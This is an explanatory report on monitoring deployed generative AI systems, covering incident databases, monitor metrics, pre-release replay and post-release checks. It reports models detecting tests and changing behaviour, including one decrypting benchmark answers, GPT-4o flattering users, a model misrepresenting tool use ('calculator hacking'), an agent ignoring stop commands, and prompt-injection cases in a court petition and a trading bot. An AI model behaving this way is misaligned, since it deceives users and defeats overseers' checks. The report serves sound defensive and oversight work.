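# Safety and security monitoring of deployed generative AI systems

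## What it means to monitor a deployed AI system

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer-service agents, produce text, images, computer code or actions in response to requests. Developers test these systems before release, mostly under controlled conditions and with questions that the testers wrote or collected themselves. Monitoring is measurement after release, when people use the system for their own purposes, some of them attack it, and its behaviour may change unintentionally.

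*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts any type of measurement as monitoring, whether continuous or one-off. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, treats a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. A system in a trial with fifty employees therefore counts as deployed, as does one that a company runs only for its own staff. The definition of monitoring excludes statistics about AI in society at large, such as how many firms have adopted it.

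### The parts of a deployed system

An AI model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. A language model, for example, takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, distinguishes the model from the system, which also includes the software, data and people that put the model to use.

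Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. When a customer types a question, the bank's software places it below a set of standing instructions, which tell the model to discuss only the bank's accounts. The software may also add passages from the bank's help pages. A filter, often a smaller model that sorts text into harmful and harmless, checks the request. The model then writes an answer, perhaps after using a tool such as a program that looks up the customer's balance. A second filter checks the answer before it appears on the screen.

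Each part can go wrong separately. If the help pages go out of date, an unchanged model will start to give wrong answers. Naveed and colleagues sort the parts into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps of agents (systems that carry out tasks by using tools or running code), the servers, and the business application. A fault in one layer often shows up in another. In ordinary software, an overloaded server returns errors that engineers know how to count, but a chatbot's answers can get worse without any error message, while it stays online, answers within a second and produces well-formed sentences.

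Nobody sees all of this. The developer, the company that trained the model, can inspect the model's internal activity and the traffic through its own servers, but not what people do with the answers. The business customer, here the bank, knows its own instructions and tools and the complaints it receives, but rarely has access to the model's internals or training data. Users see their own conversations, and a regulator sees mainly what companies report to it. Rao and colleagues found that several groups complained about this limited visibility. Developers do not learn how a customer uses their model unless the customer tells them, and privacy law or contracts may forbid the customer from sharing its logs. Employees who use a private account for work leave no trace in their employer's records. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no central operator.

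In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should connect different parties' knowledge of how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and effects follow. Until someone does, every monitoring programme's coverage (the share of a system's use that its monitors reach) is limited. Coverage is a good figure to ask for first, because even an excellent monitor catches nothing in traffic that never passes through it.

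### Why tests before release are not enough

Language models do not always give the same answer to the same request, because they choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful requests, sending each request 20 times at different temperatures and with different random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got at least one result that differed from the rest, for example a refusal in most runs and compliance in another. Some of these flips are errors by the model that graded the answers, and the rates may differ for the largest commercial systems, but testing each request only once is unreliable for those systems too. If a system gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 1,000 tries, ten test runs will miss it 99 times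 out of 100, while 100,000 live requests of that kind will produce about 100 harmful answers.

An average success rate doesn't show how much an agent's results vary from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p* for each task, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest has a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs on each task has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.36. An operator can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second may fail at any task. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, a measure that combines consistency with robustness and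 predictability.

Tests also check only the situations that somebody thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, lists three reasons why ordinary tests may mispredict how a model behaves in use: they cover too little, their prompts do not resemble real traffic, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested. Using real conversations from earlier years only partly solves this, because people now use AI differently. OpenAI researchers warn that old public conversations may miss failures in current private traffic.

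Researchers now study the last of the three reasons, test awareness, in its own right. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rank the pair correctly 76 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each closed-source family, the newest model did best. A model may have this ability without using it, but some models do use it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was taking a web research test and decrypted the answers. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

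Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models OpenAI studied did worse in safety tests of agents than in comparable real situations, the reverse of what one would expect. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a right one. In a small experiment by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt included a line about a benchmark. That line also disclosed that the benchmark measured the agent's behaviour, so the two results may well agree despite the apparent conflict. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Together,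 the studies suggest that a pre-release score can overstate or understate how safely a model behaves after release, and that an operator can find out which only by measuring real use.

Even a perfect test would describe the system only as it was on the day of the test. Vendors release new versions, operators rewrite instructions, and documents and tools change. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that they found it hard to check new features against their own policies because vendors added the features to existing products so quickly. Drift, an unintended change in behaviour or use, can occur without a new release, for example when customers start to ask about something the test set never contained.

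### The six NIST categories

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with US federal agencies, one with invited outside experts and a larger one with NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the same scheme was used for excerpts from the papers. The result is an organised catalogue of the difficulties raised by more than 200 practitioners and described in the literature. It does not measure how well any monitoring method works.

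| Category | What it measures | Obstacles in NIST's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable correct answers to compare with; no settled baselines; drift is hard to detect |
| Operations | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Logs lie scattered over many machines; indirect costs go untracked |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend; feedback forms attract mainly the unhappy |
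| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Deceptive behaviour by a model is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and guidelines | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service; rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects further downstream, such as those on human flourishing | No agreed measures of benefit; incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

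The categories overlap, as the report acknowledges. If the bank's chatbot invents a fee, functionality has failed, the customer has received a poor answer, and the bank may have broken consumer law. The scheme is most useful for catching omissions. Engineers will probably measure response times without being reminded, but they may never check whether children are using the product.

### Safety and security

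NIST's list has a category for security but none for safety. Safety concerns harm to people from any cause, while security concerns attack and misuse, even when no one is harmed. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine to an honest user has a safety problem, which NIST's scheme would place under functionality or human factors. Someone who tricks the same chatbot into revealing its confidential instructions has breached its security but may have hurt no one.

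Safety and security overlap when an attack causes the harm. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that the system reads, and an assistant that follows them might send a patient's records to a stranger. Misuse can also belong to both, as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters to pensioners. Rao and colleagues also treat it as a security problem when a model behaves differently under monitoring to hide what it is doing, even though no outside attacker is involved.

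For the people who run the monitoring, the main difference is that attackers adapt. The rate of wrong doses will probably stay the same until the system or its users change. But an attacker blocked by a filter rewords the request until it gets through, so last month's detection rate may no longer hold. Reporting also differs, and one workshop participant was still unsure where to report bad model behaviour and where to report a conventional security flaw.

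### A field without agreed methods

The first obstacle NIST lists is a lack of trusted methods, tools and standards. Workshop participants did not know what to measure, which commercial tools anyone had assessed, or what to do after detecting an anomaly. This is partly because good measures depend on how a system is used, so a bank and a therapy app need different ones. Monitoring can also intrude on privacy. Public databases of AI incidents each apply their own criteria.

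The other general obstacles are poor visibility between companies, the pace of change, incentives and resources. A company gains little by disclosing its incidents, and customers may not want to pay for monitoring. Human reviewers cannot keep up with a product that grows quickly, and qualified staff are hard to hire. Rao and colleagues list basic questions that are still open, including who should monitor, how often, and who must fix the problems found.

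Naveed and colleagues found a monitoring approach or tool in 78 sources. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported tests in live production. No source covered an entire system. Their literature search ended in June 2025, but newer work reaches similar conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls many monitoring techniques new and their limits poorly understood. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Operators therefore have to measure a tool's performance on their own traffic rather than take it on trust.

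### Four numbers that describe a monitor

Take 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are truly harmful, and a monitor that flags 65. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are harmful (20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful (16 of 65, or about 25%).

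People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. The monitor flags only one in twenty harmless conversations, yet three out of four of its alerts are false because harmless conversations are so much more common. Precision falls as harm becomes rarer. Overall accuracy is no substitute for these measures, because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 98% of the conversations correctly, compared with 94.7% for this one.

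The share of flagged conversations, 6.5%, is also a poor estimate of prevalence, here more than three times too high. The table assumes that somebody knows which conversations are harmful. In a live system, the four missed cases are mixed in with 931 harmless ones, and nobody will find them without checking conversations that the monitor didn't flag. People, or a better and slower monitor, have to decide each case. This is why the shortage of reliable correct answers in NIST's catalogue matters so much. Without such answers, an operator can count alerts but can't calculate recall.

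### The order of the work

The steps of monitoring depend on one another. An operator first decides which failures to watch for, then checks every change to the system before and after it reaches users, and keeps a record of use complete enough for later investigations. The operator then needs detectors. Some screen single conversations as they happen, while others look for organised misuse that is visible only across many accounts, or for attacks hidden in the data a system reads. Agents need monitors that follow a whole sequence of actions. Detectors find individual cases, so the operator has to measure separately how often errors and harms occur. The operator also has to decide what to do about each alert and report incidents to the authorities, whose requirements differ from country to country, even among governments that all want AI to spread.

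## Choosing which failures to watch for

No operator can watch for everything, so monitoring begins with a list of failures that would matter in the particular system. If operators write this list from memory, it will mostly contain failures they have already seen. They can extend it with little effort by using public records of failures in other people's systems, provided they know how those records came about.

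### Three collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers harms and near harms from AI systems in actual use. Anyone can submit a report, which editors review and attach to a numbered incident. Many reports are news articles, but entries from November 2026 also drew on a notice from a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a wall and a warning from Slovenia's medical chamber. By mid-November, incident numbers had reached 1,828. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added from May to July 2026 and groups them by theme, such as scams, errors in legal documents and failures of agents. An earlier roundup (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 entries from August to October 2025.

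The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then picks out incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. In mid-September 2026 the OECD site listed between 17,000 and 18,000 incidents and hazards. One was a warning by China's minister of state security about threats from AI, which would be unlikely to qualify as an incident in the AI Incident Database. The monitor is about ten times as large as that database, mainly because its rule for inclusion is looser.

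The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and collects none itself. The model assigns each incident a cause, a type of risk, a severity and a risk level under the European Union's AI Act. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* counts 1,600 classified incidents. The severity scale in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm.

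MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this coding. Two experts separately classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then settled on joint answers, which were compared with the classifications of eight language models. On severity, several models agreed with the joint answers at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but on the AI Act's risk levels four of the eight did worse than chance. With clearer instructions, the best model equalled the experts' agreement on every part of the classification. However, the researchers had based those instructions on errors from the same ten incidents, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. An operator can use the tracker to find relevant incidents, but should not copy its severity scores into a ranking,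 because two experts with the same instructions agreed so weakly.

### What went wrong in 499 incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University coded incidents by hand for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, a similar collection that people also review, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because software selects its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident they noted the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. If a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. When a chatbot persuaded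 someone to have a dog put down, for example, they assumed the advice was wrong.

| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Share of 499 | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use, such as filing unchecked text in court (23) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact (56); output unfit for its context (36); weakness against adversarial prompts (19) |
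| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic collection and use of data (86); poor training data (25) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Uses that the developer had not anticipated (6) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several failures. Harms to autonomy were the most common, in 178 incidents, and were mainly impersonation and loss of rights over one's own work or likeness. Nine incidents involved physical harm, including five that involved a death.

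Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a faked video or a magazine swamped with machine-written stories. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the direct user. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, but a language model classified the incidents in the earlier study, so the method may account for part of it. If the finding holds, a company that relies on customer complaints will miss much of the harm, because many victims are not its customers.

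Which failures to watch for also depends on the type of output. Hallucination was a common failure in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common failure in systems that produce images, video or sound. The makers of a voice generator and a text chatbot should therefore list different failures, even when they use the same records.

### What press-based records can show

It is tempting to read the table as a guide to how often each failure happens. Li and colleagues warn against this, since their sample probably does not represent real harms in either scope or frequency. The number of reports about a failure is roughly a product of three quantities:

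reports = number of uses × harms per use × chance that a harm becomes public

The databases record only the failures that are reported, so their counts can misrepresent how common each type is. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank's chatbot quotes a wrong fee to 10,000 customers and one of these errors reaches the press. Fraudsters also make 100 fake videos of bank directors, and 20 reach the press. The database would then hold 20 times as many reports of fake videos as of wrong fees, although wrong fees were 100 times as common. Li and colleagues expect sensational and easily understood failures, such as deepfakes, to be overreported. They expect underreporting of faults that companies find during development and need not disclose, and of harms that build up over months without any single event.

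Editors also influence the numbers. At least 15 of the 148 entries that Atherton lists concern Kosovo, because reports about its election prompted a search of older local coverage. Another entry, added in the same three months, concerns an arrest in 2021. Atherton cautions that such clusters do not measure how often harms occur.

Shares and trends have the same weakness. The fraction of incidents involving fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to MIT, but this could mean more fraud, more interest in fraud, or fewer reports about other things. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares 14 themes by their share of media coverage, which measures attention. Incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, according to the OECD site, but the denominator is AI news rather than uses of AI.

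Companies have far more incidents on file than the public record shows. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, notes from the same report that most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Few might therefore qualify for a database of harms. Serious cases can also surface late. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports two incidents that OpenAI classed as critical but did not discover or disclose until months afterwards.

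The databases are still useful to an operator drawing up a list of failures, because one well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. They are modelled on incident reporting in aviation and computer security, which exists so that others can avoid repeating a failure. Real cases also reveal combinations of failures. In the court cases that Li and colleagues coded, the model had invented a source and the lawyer had not checked it, and stopping either failure would have prevented the harm. Outsiders can also compile such a record without waiting for companies to volunteer information.

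*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tool behind the MIT tracker. TIME reports that Mylius is now working with others on ways to interpret the data using techniques from disease surveillance, where incomplete counts are common. This work may lead to better statistics. Until then, operators can use the databases to decide which failures to watch for, but how much effort each failure deserves depends on measurements of their own systems.

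### Failures that people overlook

Users may not report the failures that the press misses. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about 24 scenarios with a fictional chatbot, many of them based on real incidents. Half of the participants read only what the chatbot was for and had to say what could go wrong. Of their answers, 28% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% mentioned hallucination. Few mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data, though both are common in the incident databases.

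Nearly all the survey's participants already used generative AI, and most scenarios cast them as the user, which may have discouraged them from thinking of users as wrongdoers. When the researchers described complete failures and asked how likely each was, participants rated those caused by users as the most likely. So people know that misuse happens but do not think of it unprompted. The survey measured what people imagine, which may differ from what they notice when using a system. Even so, a thumbs-down button probably won't reveal much beyond bad answers.

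Some failures go unnoticed by both the press and users because nothing looks wrong. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the debate about AI safety pays too much attention to spectacular failures. Their examples of less visible ones include people who gradually stop checking a system that is usually right, and human reviewers who approve its decisions without the time or authority to question them. Such failures also weaken the checks that would have caught other errors. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common these failures are, but it gives operators a reason to monitor their monitors and reviewers as well.

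### Seven kinds of failure

Some of the 14 types of failure in the Carnegie Mellon scheme are of little use for monitoring a live system. For example, nobody can tell from a chatbot's conversations whether its developer had permission to use the training data. The scheme also has no separate type for a change in behaviour after an update, an agent that goes beyond its instructions, or monitoring that stops. The seven categories below group failures that similar monitors can detect. Numbered examples come from Atherton's list, and many of them are allegations or press reports. The other two examples are invented.

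| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| False or dangerous advice | A legal research tool reportedly produced false quotations for a court case (1572) |
| Harmful content | Chatbots reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual and violent material (1498) |
| Behaviour changed by an update | After a new release, a chatbot stops passing fraud reports to staff |
| Misuse by criminals or states | A criminal group allegedly used Google's Gemini to build websites for text-message scams (1534) |
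| Attack through data | A petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions for the court's AI system (1497) |
| Agents exceeding their instructions | An agent reportedly tried to delete its user's e-mails despite commands to stop (1542) |
| Monitoring that was itself switched off | A software change disconnects a filter, and the control screen shows no alerts for a week |

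One event can belong to several categories. If an update disconnects the filter and the chatbot then gives dangerous advice, the operator has three failures to investigate.

### A list for a bank's chatbot

The bank's chatbot from the previous section holds 60,000 conversations a month. It answers questions about accounts, looks up balances, reads documents that customers upload, changes contact details and blocks lost cards. It cannot move money. The bank and all its figures are invented.

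Safety engineers have a procedure for this called failure mode and effects analysis. They list a system's functions, ask how each could go wrong, and write down the causes and effects. Incident records help them identify what could go wrong. For each incident, the bank's team asks what conditions would allow the same thing to happen to its own chatbot.

Meta's support bot reportedly enabled strangers to take over well-known Instagram accounts (1510). To do the same at the bank, a stranger would have to persuade the chatbot to change the phone number on somebody else's account. The chatbot can change phone numbers, so the team keeps the entry on the list. A message in Morse code reportedly induced a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens (1556). The bank's chatbot has no access to payments, so the team sets that entry aside, with a note to bring it back if the bank ever gives the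 chatbot that access. The team also removes the many entries about fake videos, because a text chatbot does not produce them, though the bank's fraud department still has to deal with them.

The team then adds two failures that the press rarely reports, changes after an update and monitoring that stops. It ranks all the failures by the worst harm that one case could plausibly cause, and breaks ties by how long the failure could go unnoticed. The team does not consider frequency yet, because nobody knows how often each failure happens. This rule puts physical harm at the top, although a count of press reports would have put it near the bottom. Stopped monitoring comes second because it could conceal any of the other failures.

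| Rank and failure | Grounds for listing it | Signal | Owner | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A customer in debt mentions suicide and gets an answer about overdraft fees | Entries on chatbots and self-harm | Classifier detects distress, but no handover to staff follows | Head of customer care | One confirmed case |
| 2. Monitoring stops | Bank's own analysis | A test message every hour that the filter should flag | Head of IT operations | One missing alert |
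| 3. A stranger takes over an account | 1510 | New phone number, then a password reset within 24 hours | Head of fraud prevention | Six in a day, or one confirmed takeover |
| 4. Hidden text in an uploaded document triggers an action | 1497 | An action that the customer did not request, after the chatbot has read a document | Head of security | One confirmed case |
| 5. An answer reveals another customer's data | 1471, exposure of data inside Meta | Account number in an answer does not match the logged-in customer | Data protection officer | One confirmed case |
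| 6. The chatbot blocks a card without a request | 1542 | Customers who reverse a block within an hour | Head of card services | 2% of blocks in a week |
| 7. The chatbot quotes a wrong fee or deadline | Hallucination in 56 of 499 incidents | Staff check 200 random answers a week | Head of service quality | Two wrong answers |
| 8. An update changes how the chatbot behaves | Bank's own analysis | Share of conversations that end with a handover to staff | Release manager | A fifth above or below the monthly average |

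Each failure has a single owner, who may switch off the affected function without asking a committee. The team sets the thresholds in advance, since people are more inclined to explain an alert away once it has arrived. The threshold is one confirmed case for the most serious failures and a number that the bank can defend for the others.

For account takeovers, suppose that an average of two customers a day change their phone number and then reset their password for innocent reasons. If these events are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. An alert threshold of six would then produce a false alert on 1.7% of days, or about once every two months, which the fraud team can accept. An attacker who takes over five accounts a day raises the average to seven, and the count reaches six on 70% of days. But an attacker who takes over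 one account a day raises the average only to three, so the count reaches six on just 8% of days, and the attack would continue for about 12 days, on average, before the first alert.

A threshold of five would catch the slow attacker on 18% of days but would raise a false alarm every 19 days. Neither threshold reliably catches such an attacker, so the table also lists a single confirmed takeover as a trigger, whatever the day's count. This trigger works only if the staff who take calls from locked-out customers know to report every such call to the fraud team.

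## Checking every change before and after it reaches users

One failure on the bank's list is an update that changes how the chatbot behaves. Adding a sentence to the standing instructions, tightening a filter or changing the servers can alter thousands of answers, even when the model stays the same. Careful operators put every update through the same checks, starting with ones that take little effort and expose no customers to the new version.

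| Check | What the operator does | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Puts the same questions to the old and new versions | Known failures that return; broken formats | Anything nobody wrote a question about |
| Replay | Has the new version write the next answer in recent real conversations | Shifts in how often failures occur; some unforeseen failures | Rare harms; how customers would have replied |
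| Expert trial use | Asks experienced staff to talk to the new version at length | Odd tone and other faults that have no measure yet | Rare faults |
| Group comparison (A/B test) | Gives the new version to randomly chosen customers while the rest keep the old one | Effects on whatever the operator measures | Everything else; small effects in small groups |
| Staged rollout | Widens use in steps, for example from 1% to 10% to everyone | Large faults; overloaded servers | Rare harms and slow ones |

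If a fault appears after release, the operator restores the previous version, a step called a rollback. This works only if someone has kept the old instructions and filters and the vendor still offers the old model. A rollback also helps with diagnosis, because a fault that disappears when the change is undone probably came from that change. It doesn't help customers who have already acted on a bad answer.

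Fixed tests are good at catching broken formats, which matter when other software reads the answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial of programming tasks on several versions of Claude. One version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but chance variation between answers could also explain a single failure. An operator should therefore repeat a failed test before blaming the vendor.

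A company can also test changes on simulated customers before real ones see them. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a financial company with a large business in Brazil, does this for its card-support agent. Software simulates both the customers and the results of the agent's tools, so no test can reissue a real card. The team states in advance what a change should improve, and only versions that meet this criterion go on to a comparison with real customers. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations, the team chose a new model. In live use, it raised the share of sessions completed without human help by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. Because the tool results are simulated, these tests can't reveal faults in the company's card systems. The two live measures can also miss wrong answers,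 since a customer who believes one may leave satisfied and never ask for a person.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI's researchers forecast a new model's misbehaviour. They pick recent ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. After release, the same grader checks real traffic, so the researchers can compare the forecast with what happened. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

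Replay correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 84% of the cases where its rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories that allowed a comparison with a set of prompts on which earlier models had failed, replay was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%, little better than chance. Replay also largely avoids models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real conversations (5.4%), but it classified nearly all the traditional tests as tests.

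Predicting exact rates was harder. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

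Most of that error came from differences between the test set-up and the live system. The researchers found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any operator can run the same check before trusting a replay. If the current version doesn't reproduce its known failure rate when replayed on its own conversations, the set-up needs fixing first.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also produces only one answer per conversation, so it can't show a model misleading a customer over several turns. Old conversations also contain no questions about a new product.

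### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI checked an update to GPT-4o with fixed tests, expert trials and group comparisons, but still had to withdraw it within days of release. GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them too readily.

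OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

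The fixed tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery. The release process had no test for flattery, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers released the new version on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

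A larger trial group would probably not have helped, because OpenAI's group comparisons measure thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much they use the product. A model that training has pushed towards winning approval will do well in a test that measures approval. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, usage and user feedback had revealed the problem, and late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions to reduce the flattery. A full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours, so the update was live for four to five days. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update because such answers could affect users' mental health, make them emotionally dependent or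 encourage risky behaviour.

The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account, dated 2 May, also cited the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers. OpenAI said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the group comparison looks good. It said it would give some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

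### Flattery in later models

Models still flatter users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 opening messages, each asking for advice and stating which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

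Anthropic's measurements of its models are more encouraging. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that a classifier found flattery in 9% of conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The company then replayed conversations in which earlier models had flattered someone. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people about half as often as Opus 4.6. Because the test deliberately used bad cases, it can rank the two models but is a poor guide to how often they flatter people in everyday use. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 later averaged 1.60 on Anthropic's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5.

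Results also depend on how the tester reaches the model. Most researchers use the API, which lets software send requests directly to a model, while the public uses an app or website with its own instructions and filters. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models on the same personal conflicts through both the API and the website. ChatGPT gave flattering answers in 81.6% of cases on its website and 63.6% through the API. Claude and Gemini also flattered more on their websites, but DeepSeek flattered less. An operator who runs a fixed test set through the API may therefore be testing a different setup from the one customers use.

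A test result is also hard to interpret without its date and route of access. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced fewer delusions. But when they tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. The study had only 56 conversations, so its exact figures are uncertain.

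### The Claude faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse even though Anthropic had not retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the systems that ran the model.

On 5 August some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which were configured for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers sharply increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

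Two more faults began in late August. A wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Another change triggered a hidden bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, which sometimes removed the most probable next word from the options.

Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers could not easily examine the bad answers because privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms also differed across platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

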